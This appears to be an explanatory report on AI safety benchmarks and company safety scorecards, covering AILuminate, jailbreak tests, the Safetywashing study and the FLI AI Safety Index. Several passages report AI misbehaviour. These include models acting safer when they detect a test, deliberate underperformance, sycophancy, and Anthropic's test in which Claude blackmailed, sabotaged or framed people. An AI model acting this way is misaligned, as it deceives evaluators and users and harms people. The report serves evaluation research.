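The percentages of answers flagged as unsafe probably overstate how often the chatbots answer unsafely. MLCommons tuned its judges to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, and Ghosh and colleagues accept that the judges therefore flag many safe ones. They argue that this distorts the grades less, because the grades compare each chatbot with a reference system about which the judges make the same mistakes.

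That is only partly right. Suppose the judges miss 5% of unsafe answers and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones.

| System | Truly unsafe | Flagged | True ratio to reference | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10% | 18.5% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Safer chatbot | 5% | 14.3% | 0.5 | 0.77 |
| Worse chatbot | 20% | 27.0% | 2.0 | 1.46 |

The safer chatbot deserves Very Good and the worse one deserves Fair, but both get Good. False alarms add a similar amount to every score, which pulls the ratios toward 1. At these error rates, the judges would flag 10% of a perfectly safe chatbot's answers, so it would also get only Good. The real error rates may be lower, but no chatbot can earn Excellent if the judges wrongly flag more than one safe answer in a thousand. No system has earned that grade yet. Having people check the flagged answers would remove most of the false alarms, but they would have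 to read a thousand or more hazardous answers per chatbot.

### A million conversations a day

A chatbot's failure rate on AILuminate differs from its failure rate in use because every benchmark prompt is hazardous, while most people ask chatbots about recipes, essays and code. To estimate the number of unsafe answers in use, a buyer also needs to know how often real users make hazardous requests. The figures below are for a service with a million conversations a day.

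| Share of hazardous requests that get an unsafe answer | If 1 in 10,000 conversations is hazardous | If 1 in 1,000 is | If 1 in 100 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, the limit for Excellent | One every ten days | 1 a day | 10 a day |
| 5% | 5 a day | 50 a day | 500 a day |
| 15% | 15 a day | 150 a day | 1,500 a day |

In the middle column, a chatbot graded Excellent would still give about 365 unsafe answers a year. The share of hazardous requests affects this number as much as the grade does, and that share varies by service. A helpline for teenagers will receive far more messages about self-harm than an accounting assistant, so the helpline's owner should look at the self-harm grade rather than the overall one.

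The table also leaves out severity. AILuminate counts a defamatory sentence and working instructions for nerve gas as one violation each.

### Results, including jailbreaks

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives English-language grades for 15 systems. Four earned Very Good, including two versions of Claude 3.5, and eight earned Good, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Two earned Fair. OLMo, an older and less safety-tuned model that MLCommons included as a control, earned Poor. All the models date from 2024, so the grades are little help in choosing between the models on sale at the end of 2026.

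The grades show how much a filter can help. Mistral Large got Fair on its own and Good with a filter on its output. If a company quotes the better grade but switches off the filter to save money, that grade doesn't apply to the system it runs.

MLCommons later ran a set of ordinary hazardous prompts, repeated the test with jailbreak techniques such as role-play and encoding, and called the difference in scores the "Resilience Gap". According to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, the average safety score of 39 text models fell by 19.81 percentage points. *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports that 35 of the 39 models got a lower grade under attack, with six dropping two grades, and that none was graded above Good.

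Buyers cannot use these results to choose a model, because MLCommons withheld the models' names. It also warns in its FAQ that the judges' error rates are "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions". MLCommons planned a full version of the test for early 2026 but still describes it as a draft. In February 2026, it published a revised method that begins by classifying the attacks (MLCommons, 2026).

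Even a finished version may understate the risk, because a fixed list of attacks does not adapt to its target. For the AILuminate paper, the company PRISM Eval built a tool that revises its prompts after each attempt. In a preliminary analysis, the prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Techniques that worked on one system often failed on another.

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, has tested newer models. It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300. A price is easier for buyers to interpret than a grade because they can imagine which attackers would spend that much.

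On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that rewards models for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. AILuminate measures only whether models refuse harmful requests, so a chatbot that refused everything would do very well on it.

### The "Safetywashing" study

AILuminate's prompts are at least clearly about harm. On some other safety benchmarks, a model can score well just by being generally capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigated how common this is. The title refers to presenting gains in general capability as gains in safety.

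They first gave each model a single capability score, based on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the tests on a common scale by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation. They then used principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted sum of the tests on which the models differ most:

capability of model i = w_1 z_i1 + w_2 z_i2 + … + w_12 z_i,12

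Here z_i1 is model i's standardised score on the first test, and w_1 is that test's weight. For the 26 chat models in the study, this one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores across all 12 tests.

The researchers then compared the models' order on capability with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

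where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A result of 1 means the orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

An invented example with five models and two capability tests illustrates the method, which gives each test a weight of 1/√2 when the two are positively correlated.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Capability score | Capability rank | Rank on safety benchmark X | Rank on safety benchmark Y |
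|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | −1.0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 50 | 30 | −1.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 60 | 40 | −0.5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| D | 70 | 60 | 1.0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| E | 80 | 70 | 2.0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Model D is 10 points above average on both tests, where the standard deviation is 14.1. Its standardised scores are therefore both 0.71, and its capability score is (0.71 + 0.71) / √2 = 1.0. For benchmark X, the squared rank differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, and a developer could raise its score on X just by training a bigger model. For Y, the squared rank differences add up to 18, so ρ is 0.1.

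The study's real results varied widely. Ren and colleagues scored every benchmark so that higher meant safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 78.7% |
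| GPQA | Graduate-level science, also used in supervision research | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' preferences | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social bias when the facts are unclear | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful or power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Resisting the user's mistaken view | −66.8% |

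Six of these 11 benchmarks correlated with capability at more than 60%, while the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. The negative correlations mean that, among these 2024 models, the more capable ones were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear.

A benchmark's name doesn't reliably show which group it belongs in. The researchers measured calibration, meaning whether a model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident, in two standard ways. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while the other measure had a 20.1% correlation. Because the Brier score depends partly on accuracy, a developer could use it to report better calibration after improving only the model's knowledge.

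### Does correlation show that a benchmark measures capability?

Developers have been making models more capable and improving their safety training at the same time. A newer model may get a better safety score because its developer worked harder on safety, and the benchmark's scores would then correlate with capability even though the benchmark doesn't measure it.

Suppose an older generation has three models and a newer one has three more capable models. Within each generation, the more capable models are less safe, but every newer model is safer than every older one. The correlation between capability and safety across all six models is 54%. Someone who saw only that figure might conclude that making models more capable makes them safer, even though the opposite is true within each generation.

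Ren and colleagues say that a high correlation means a benchmark "likely" measures capability. They also report correlations with the computing power used in training, which were similar for most benchmarks. These correlations don't answer the objection, because newer models also use more computing power.

Their results for base models are a better answer, because these models have not yet had the training that turns them into chatbots, which is where most safety training happens. Among base models, TruthfulQA still had a 69.7% correlation with capability, and MT-Bench had 64.2%. More careful safety training can hardly explain that. If it explained the pattern in general, newer chat models should also have become more resistant to flattery, but they became less resistant.

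The objection is stronger for benchmarks that test whether a model refuses dangerous requests. A base model has had little training in refusing requests, so comparing base models provides little evidence about these benchmarks. The cleanest test would compare one model before and after safety training, with its capability held roughly constant.

The study is also more relevant to researchers than to buyers. A hospital wants a chatbot that repeats fewer medical myths, whether the improvement comes from safety work or a larger model. But a developer that cites TruthfulQA as proof that it is committed to safety may be taking credit for an improvement that any larger model would have shown. Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability, which would let readers discount such claims.

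A larger analysis suggests that safety benchmarks measure a few distinct things, with a lot of repetition. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied a method from educational testing to eight benchmarks and 192 models. They found that three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. For several of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's full score. Testing can therefore be much cheaper, but thousands of prompts can also provide less evidence than their number suggests.

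### Whether a good score predicts safe behaviour

MLCommons says on its French results page that its tests have only "negative predictive power", meaning that they can reveal weaknesses but can't show that a system has none.

Some models behave better when they recognise a test, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned. Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe answers to 5% of hazardous requests from real users but none when it detects a test. If it detects 80% of the test prompts, its measured failure rate will be 1%, and more prompts of the same kind won't correct the error. Specially written prompts may be easier to recognise than real ones. The questionnaire at the end of the AILuminate paper lists giveaways, such as prompts of a known length, among the ways a benchmark can fail. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that their method could detect simple cases of deliberate underperformance,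 though a subtler model might escape notice.

Contamination occurs when test prompts end up in a model's training data. Keeping the prompts secret helps prevent this, but MLCommons has to send them to a developer's servers to test a model hosted there, and the developer could record them. MLCommons asks developers not to record the prompts, and keeps reserve prompts that it can swap in. A model that does much better on the old prompts than on the new ones was probably trained on the old ones.

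A weak model can also look safe by accident. In a pilot test with images, the AILuminate team found that some open systems avoided unsafe answers because they misunderstood the request. A better version of the same model might understand the request and answer it. None of the automated judges in the pilot accurately reproduced the human verdicts.

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) collects problems of this kind in a register called BenchRisk. The register began with an earlier MLCommons benchmark, whose developers worried about giving people "a false sense of safety". It lists ways a score could be wrong but doesn't measure how wrong the score is. To measure that, a developer could have reviewers grade a random sample of real hazardous conversations, with personal details removed, and publish the failure rate next to the benchmark score. If ten developers did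 this, buyers would find out whether the grades put chatbots in the right order.

### Training close to the test

Developers can also train a model on cases that resemble the test without seeing its prompts. The best evidence on what this does is in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). It studied a test that puts a model in a fictional dilemma where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

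The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained copies of the model on examples of an AI behaving well in them.

| Extra training | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with an AI that does nothing wrong | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with an AI that also explains its ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the explained version | about 1% |

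Kutasov and colleagues report that training close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered other situations. They call such training risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without doing much to solve it. Someone who saw only the test figures, for example, would conclude that the last model was about 20 times safer than the first.

A different kind of training generalised better. The researchers had the model practise advising users who faced ethical dilemmas. This was much less like the test, because the model was talking to a person rather than acting for itself. About three million tokens of this training (a token is a word or part of one) matched the result from 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test, and the model also did best overall in the audit. The result depended heavily on the quality of the answers. When the researchers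 skipped a step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit Anthropic's written principles, the model misbehaved on the test 19% of the time.

The commercial models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had received some of the training that resembled the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never used blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A customer who relied on the blackmail score would have overestimated how well Sonnet 4.5 behaved elsewhere.

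These are one company's experiments on its own older models, and the audits are tests too, so the results don't show how the models treated real customers. But the finding is more believable because Anthropic had little to gain from admitting that a good score for one of its own products was partly misleading. Developers may also be tempted to train on AILuminate's practice prompts. MLCommons advises against this and can ban a company that tunes its system to the test, but only if it detects the tuning.

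### How scores become public claims

Safety scores reach the public mainly through developers, who choose which ones to report. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers and others had used only 12 to evaluate leading models by March 2024. With so many to choose from, a developer can leave out the benchmarks on which it does badly, much as it could publish only its best variant on Chatbot Arena. Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had presented a question-answering test as a safety measure. The test's creators had included it only for comparison, and its correlation with capability was 76.8%. Scores also count toward grades for whole companies. For example, the Future of Life Institute (2025) used a Stanford benchmark as one of its indicators.

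MLCommons wants its results to have a more formal role in purchasing. In February 2026 it announced an assurance programme backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm (MLCommons, 2026). The programme is meant to give developers practice and official tests, and turn the results into a risk label for non-specialists. A good benchmark could supply the failure rates that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate leaves out. But a label would hide the judges' error margins and the choice of reference system even more than a grade does. Two of the backers also make models that the label could cover.

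News outlets often repeat a tester's description of itself. When AILuminate came out, insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) said the benchmark offered "a scientific, independent analysis", although staff of the companies it graded had helped build it.

Companies that sell AI security tools also run their own tests. Cisco (2026) tested 15 models, keeps a public leaderboard, and criticises AILuminate for testing only single exchanges rather than long conversations. The criticism is fair, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this limitation themselves. Cisco also sells protection against the attacks it tests, so it benefits when buyers believe models are unsafe without that protection.

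Gray Swan, another security company, publishes its test results as claims about particular models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a safety report for each of 78 models. In November 2026, Gray Swan reported that a single jailbreak attempt had a 1.4% chance of getting past the safeguards against chemical weapons requests in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and a 5.7% chance in Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt were independent, an attacker who made 50 would succeed at least once 51% of the time with Astra and 95% of the time with Neon. Real attempts are not independent, but 1.4% still greatly understates the risk from a persistent attacker.

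*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026), published on the news site iAfrica on 2 December, reported that open models had fared worst. The article's tags name Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, so the tracker is probably Gray Swan's. If so, it is independent in that Gray Swan did not make the models, but the company writes the benchmarks, keeps the prompts private and runs the tests itself. Secrecy keeps the prompts out of training data, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the tests. Gray Swan could let a university or a government institute rerun a sample of the prompts under a confidentiality agreement and publish how closely the results agreed.

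## The AI Safety Index and other company scorecards

Buyers and regulators want to know how an AI developer handles risk, not only how its current model scores on benchmarks, since it may replace that model within months. Company scorecards grade the developer itself. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology and has published four editions of the index since 2024. The latest, *AI Safety Index* (2026), gave nine companies grades from C+ to F.

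### How the institute grades a company

The institute used Arena's April 2026 leaderboards to find the developers of the most capable models. It also considered which companies were still investing in such models, and required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. The regional requirement is probably why Mistral appeared for the first time. DeepSeek had dropped out of the top ten but stayed in the index for one more edition.

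Staff then gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains until 3 June 2026, using companies' documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey on matters companies seldom disclose, such as their whistleblowing rules. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the survey.

Seven experts on AI and its governance read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in each domain, though some reviewers did not grade every domain. They worked from written grading standards but had no fixed weights for the indicators, so one reviewer could give the most weight to benchmarks and another to lawsuits. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores.

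| | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 | D- |
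| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 | F |

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for finding and limiting catastrophic risks. Existential safety covers the developer's preparations for AI that could match or exceed human abilities and escape control.

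### Recomputing Anthropic's score

The institute counts an A as 4.0, a B as 3.0 and so on down to 0 for an F. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. Anthropic's six letters therefore give:

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 15.3 / 6 = 2.55

The published score is 2.66. The difference probably comes from rounding, because the institute averages the numbers and then appears to round each result down to a letter. All nine published scores are higher than the scores calculated from the letters, by 0.06 to 0.31.

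Rounding down also affects the headline results. Anthropic's 2.66 is only 0.04 short of a B-, and OpenAI's 2.28 is 0.02 short of a C+. (The report's text gives OpenAI a C+, while its table says C.) If the institute rounded to the nearest letter, Anthropic would have a B-, xAI and DeepSeek would have a D-, and only Mistral would fail. Rounding down is defensible, since a company must fully meet the standard for a grade to receive it, but the finding that "no company scored above a C+" depends partly on this choice.

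Averaging lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. Anthropic's D+ for existential safety and B+ for information sharing average 2.3, a C+. A reader who thinks openness cannot compensate for lacking a credible plan to control a dangerous system could instead judge each company by its lowest grade. Anthropic and OpenAI would then tie at D+, Google DeepMind would get a D, and the other six would fail.

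Other weightings also change the results. The scores below use the published letters, with the remaining weight spread evenly over the other five domains.

| | Equal weights | Existential safety counts for half | Current harms counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.05 | 2.61 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 1.78 | 2.06 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 1.57 | 1.97 |
| Meta | 1.05 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
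| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0.41 | 1.09 |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0.34 | 1.02 |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The top three companies are hard to reorder because Anthropic's grades are at least as good as OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's are at least as good as Google DeepMind's. The order below them depends on how much weight the reader gives each domain. If the current harms domain counts for half of the overall score, Meta falls from fourth to sixth and DeepSeek overtakes xAI.

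### What the 37 indicators measure

The institute groups its indicators by subject. Grouping them by the kind of evidence they require gives a different picture.

| Kind of evidence | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 8 | Publishing system prompts (a model's standing instructions); publishing the whistleblowing policy; answering the institute's survey |
| Commitments and processes | 24 | The four parts of a safety framework; outside testing before release; signing the EU's code of practice; company structure |
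| Measured behaviour | 5 | Four sets of benchmark results; the record of serious incidents |

Some indicators could go in other rows. For example, the one on reporting culture covers how companies have treated staff who raised concerns, which is arguably behaviour. But all five indicators in the last row belong to the current harms domain, so measured behaviour could determine at most a sixth of the overall score, even if reviewers ignored everything else in that domain.

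The incident record is harder to interpret than a benchmark because it isn't adjusted for the number of users. A company with a billion users will face more lawsuits than an equally careful one with a million. The institute says its reliance on benchmarks and documented incidents probably understates the harm.

### Gaining a grade without becoming safer

xAI needs only 0.05 more to move from F to D-. A rise of one step in a single domain, such as from D to D+ in information sharing, would add 0.3 / 6 = 0.05. Answering the survey, as xAI did for earlier editions, might be enough.

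A company can also earn credit by signing commitments and statements. Four of the nine have no safety framework, and the report says their only credit in that domain was for signing safety commitments, which one reviewer called "generic". However, it also mentions a small raise for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud because they have safety teams. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed the institute's own October 2025 statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company can therefore lose credit for disagreeing with the institute's policy.

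In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) listed ways to raise a score "with relatively modest effort". It advised four companies, including Anthropic, to publish their whistleblowing policies, as OpenAI had done, and Anthropic has since published one. The same edition credited Anthropic with the only human trials testing whether AI helps people create biological threats. Such trials are expensive, and by July 2026 no company was running them on the flagship models the institute graded. Anthropic's risk assessment grade rose from C+ to B after the company left out the trials, then fell back to C+.

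Publishing a policy can still make a company safer. Staff can quote it when a manager tries to silence them, and outsiders can point out what it lacks. Reviewers also compared policies with conduct. They thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable, for example, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

The grades for safety frameworks are more troubling. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that unilateral promise in February 2026, arguing that the risk depends on what every developer does. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks still rose from C+ to B-, even though one reviewer wrote that dropping the promise had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

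The panel found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their pause commitments too. Meta's framework grade also rose, OpenAI's stayed the same and Google DeepMind's fell.

Anthropic's higher grade can be defended. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for risk reports and outside review of them, which may do more good than a promise the company might have broken under pressure. But a reader who saw only the letter grade would conclude that Anthropic's commitments had become stronger, when the company had dropped the commitment the panel most wanted it to keep.

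### Changes since 2024

The first edition, in 2024, covered six companies. Later editions are similar enough to compare, though the institute changed the indicators and the panel each time.

| | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
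| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, but xAI and Z.ai fell so far that it would have come fourth even if its score had stayed at 1.10. The higher rank alone is therefore not evidence that the index succeeded, though Meta did answer the survey this time and publish a more detailed framework.

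Much of xAI's fall came from governance, where its grade went from D to F, and information sharing, where it went from C to D. Survey answers probably matter most in these domains, and xAI did not send any. The company may have become less safe, but not answering the survey would have lowered its grade even if it had not.

DeepSeek's score on the Future of Life Institute's index nearly tripled and then fell by more than half, although the company did not answer the survey for either of the last two editions. The December edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2025) was the first to give reviewers a detailed explanation of Chinese regulation, and two new reviewers joined its panel. That edition also credited DeepSeek's staff with speaking more openly about risks. The new method probably explains some of the rise. It doesn't explain the later fall, because the institute kept the section on China,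 but two other reviewers had left by then.

A company's grade can also change because the tests change. OpenAI's grade for current harms fell from B in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) to C- five months later, in December. Between the two reports, the institute replaced two tests of resistance to attack with a different set of benchmarks and graded a newer model. The December panel also urged OpenAI to do more to prevent suicides among users, so the lower grade may reflect both real harm and new tests.

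The institute could separate these effects by giving each new panel a few of the previous edition's evidence files, with the dates removed. If the new reviewers graded the old evidence more harshly than the previous panel did, some of the apparent decline would be due to the change in reviewers.

The index may also have made companies more willing to take part. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that companies had shown almost no interest at first. Five companies answered in December 2025 and five in July 2026, with Meta replacing xAI. Tegmark has an interest in saying the index works, and laws may also explain some of the changes. California now requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, so a company that published one after a bad grade may have been preparing for the law.

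News outlets mostly report the grades as a warning about the industry. Fortune (2025) singled out the Ds and Fs for existential safety, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the weakened promises. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) was more practical. It told business buyers that the index is a better guide to how vendors are governed than to which product is safest, and that they should also ask for current test results. Even the top company got only a C+, so the index is less useful in marketing than Gartner's charts.

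### An advocacy group as grader

The institute campaigns on the subject it grades. When the July grades were released, Tegmark said that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff". Axios points out that the panel includes prominent researchers and advocates who share serious concerns about advanced AI. A panel that expected less danger might have given existential safety less weight or graded it more generously.

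On the other hand, neither the Future of Life Institute nor its reviewers lose a fee by giving a bad grade. The reviewers are volunteers, according to the institute's summary. The institute publishes its indicators, its evidence and the companies' survey answers, so a company can show that a fact is wrong. Readers can correct for the institute's views more easily than for a hidden payment, because anyone can remove the existential safety column and recalculate the averages. Without that column, Anthropic's letter grades average 2.8 and the companies stay in the same order.

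The small panel is a bigger problem for close results. The institute keeps individual grades confidential and does not publish how far reviewers disagreed. Suppose four reviewers grade each domain and their grades have a standard deviation of 0.7, about two grade steps. If the errors were independent, the standard error would be 0.7 / √4 = 0.35 for a domain and 0.35 / √6 = 0.14 for the overall score across six domains. A margin of two standard errors, 0.28, would be slightly larger than the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would be too small to rank one above the other. The institute could publish the range of grades in each domain without naming the reviewers.

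The institute admits that, because its evidence is mostly documents, it struggles to tell poor disclosure from poor practice and has to assume companies' official reports are true. No company has offered the panel the access that an inside review would need. The only alternative to a grade based on documents is therefore no comparative grade at all, which is a good reason to publish the index but not to treat it as an audit.

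Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safety controls. The complaint is fair for the indicator on whether fine-tuning can disable a model's safeguards, because a company that releases its weights cannot control what others do with them. It doesn't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework and didn't answer the survey. Mistral also described open, independently scrutinised models as a check on a few powerful companies, but it does badly even on a scorecard that measures only transparency.

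### SaferAI, the Transparency Index and AI Lab Watch

That scorecard is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford and other universities compile. It has 100 indicators of what developers disclose, from training data to their models' economic effects. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies. IBM got 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Mistral was also in the bottom group, after losing 37 points in a year.

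The average fell from 58 to 40 partly because of new indicators and newly included companies. But Meta, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Amazon, which the researchers had also scored the year before, all lost points, and some disclosures disappeared. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs reported the computing power used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not. Companies that wrote their own transparency reports scored considerably better than those whose information the researchers had to find, so the scores partly measure how much effort companies put into reporting.

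SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, grades only safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. A framework combining the best provision any company had adopted on each criterion would have scored 51%.

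SaferAI publishes a quotation and its reasoning for all 780 scores, so its judgments are easier to check than those of the institute's panel. But it scores whether a company has made a commitment, not whether the commitment is good. A company can therefore score well by setting a danger threshold so high that no model reaches it in time. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third, which means it was grading its own advice.

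Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch alone, listing actions that AI companies should take and scoring how far they had taken them. In a copy of the site from July 2025, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Google DeepMind 26% for planning and Anthropic 14%, which reverses their order in the institute's index. He stopped maintaining the site that September.

The scorecards agree on some companies and differ sharply on others.

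| | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | SaferAI | Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 34% | Middle group |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 33% | Middle group |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 20% | Middle group (as Google) |
| xAI | 1.17 | 16% | 14, joint last |
| Meta | 1.10 | 21% | Middle group |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | No framework to score | Middle group |

For the five companies that both the institute and SaferAI graded, the rank correlation is 0.7. Two random orderings would agree at least that well about 12% of the time, so this is weak evidence of agreement, though both organizations put Anthropic and OpenAI first and second.

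The scorecards disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead, whereas AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% overall and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that other scorecards count research and model documentation as well as written commitments. That can't be the whole explanation, because the institute grades frameworks under SaferAI's own four headings and still gave Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+ in December 2025. SaferAI marked Google DeepMind down for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", which the institute's reviewers evidently objected to less.

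xAI's record on openness is just as hard to pin down. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave it a C for information sharing, the same as Google DeepMind and well above Meta's D-. Wan and colleagues placed it last that same month. xAI had published system prompts and answered the institute's survey, but had disclosed little about its data, computing power or users. A buyer who asks whether xAI is transparent needs to say about what.

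Absolute scores depend even more on the standard. In an earlier comparison, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence checked company policies against 42 recommended practices and found that the best company met 82% of them. SaferAI's best score is 34%, largely because SaferAI compares AI developers with industries that have managed dangerous technology for decades.

When the scorecards agree, their agreement is not fully independent. The institute takes its framework indicators and some of its evidence from SaferAI, and part of its list of safety research from AI Lab Watch. If SaferAI missed a weakness in a framework, the institute's reviewers could easily miss it too.

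## Changing who pays and checks the assessor

Most of the intermediaries described so far either take money from the companies they judge or rely on what those companies choose to disclose. The best evidence that changing this arrangement makes assessors more honest comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to hire an outside auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and reports to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the system had strong safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for filing false reports.

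Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator at 473 plants. They randomly placed about half of the plants in a reformed system, which differed from the ordinary one in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Plants in the ordinary system reported paying about 24,000, which was less than a proper set of measurements cost.
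3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeats.

For each pollutant p, the researchers calculated:

Δ_p = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / standard deviation of repeat readings

They averaged the water results and the air results separately, then averaged those two figures. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed at 45,000.

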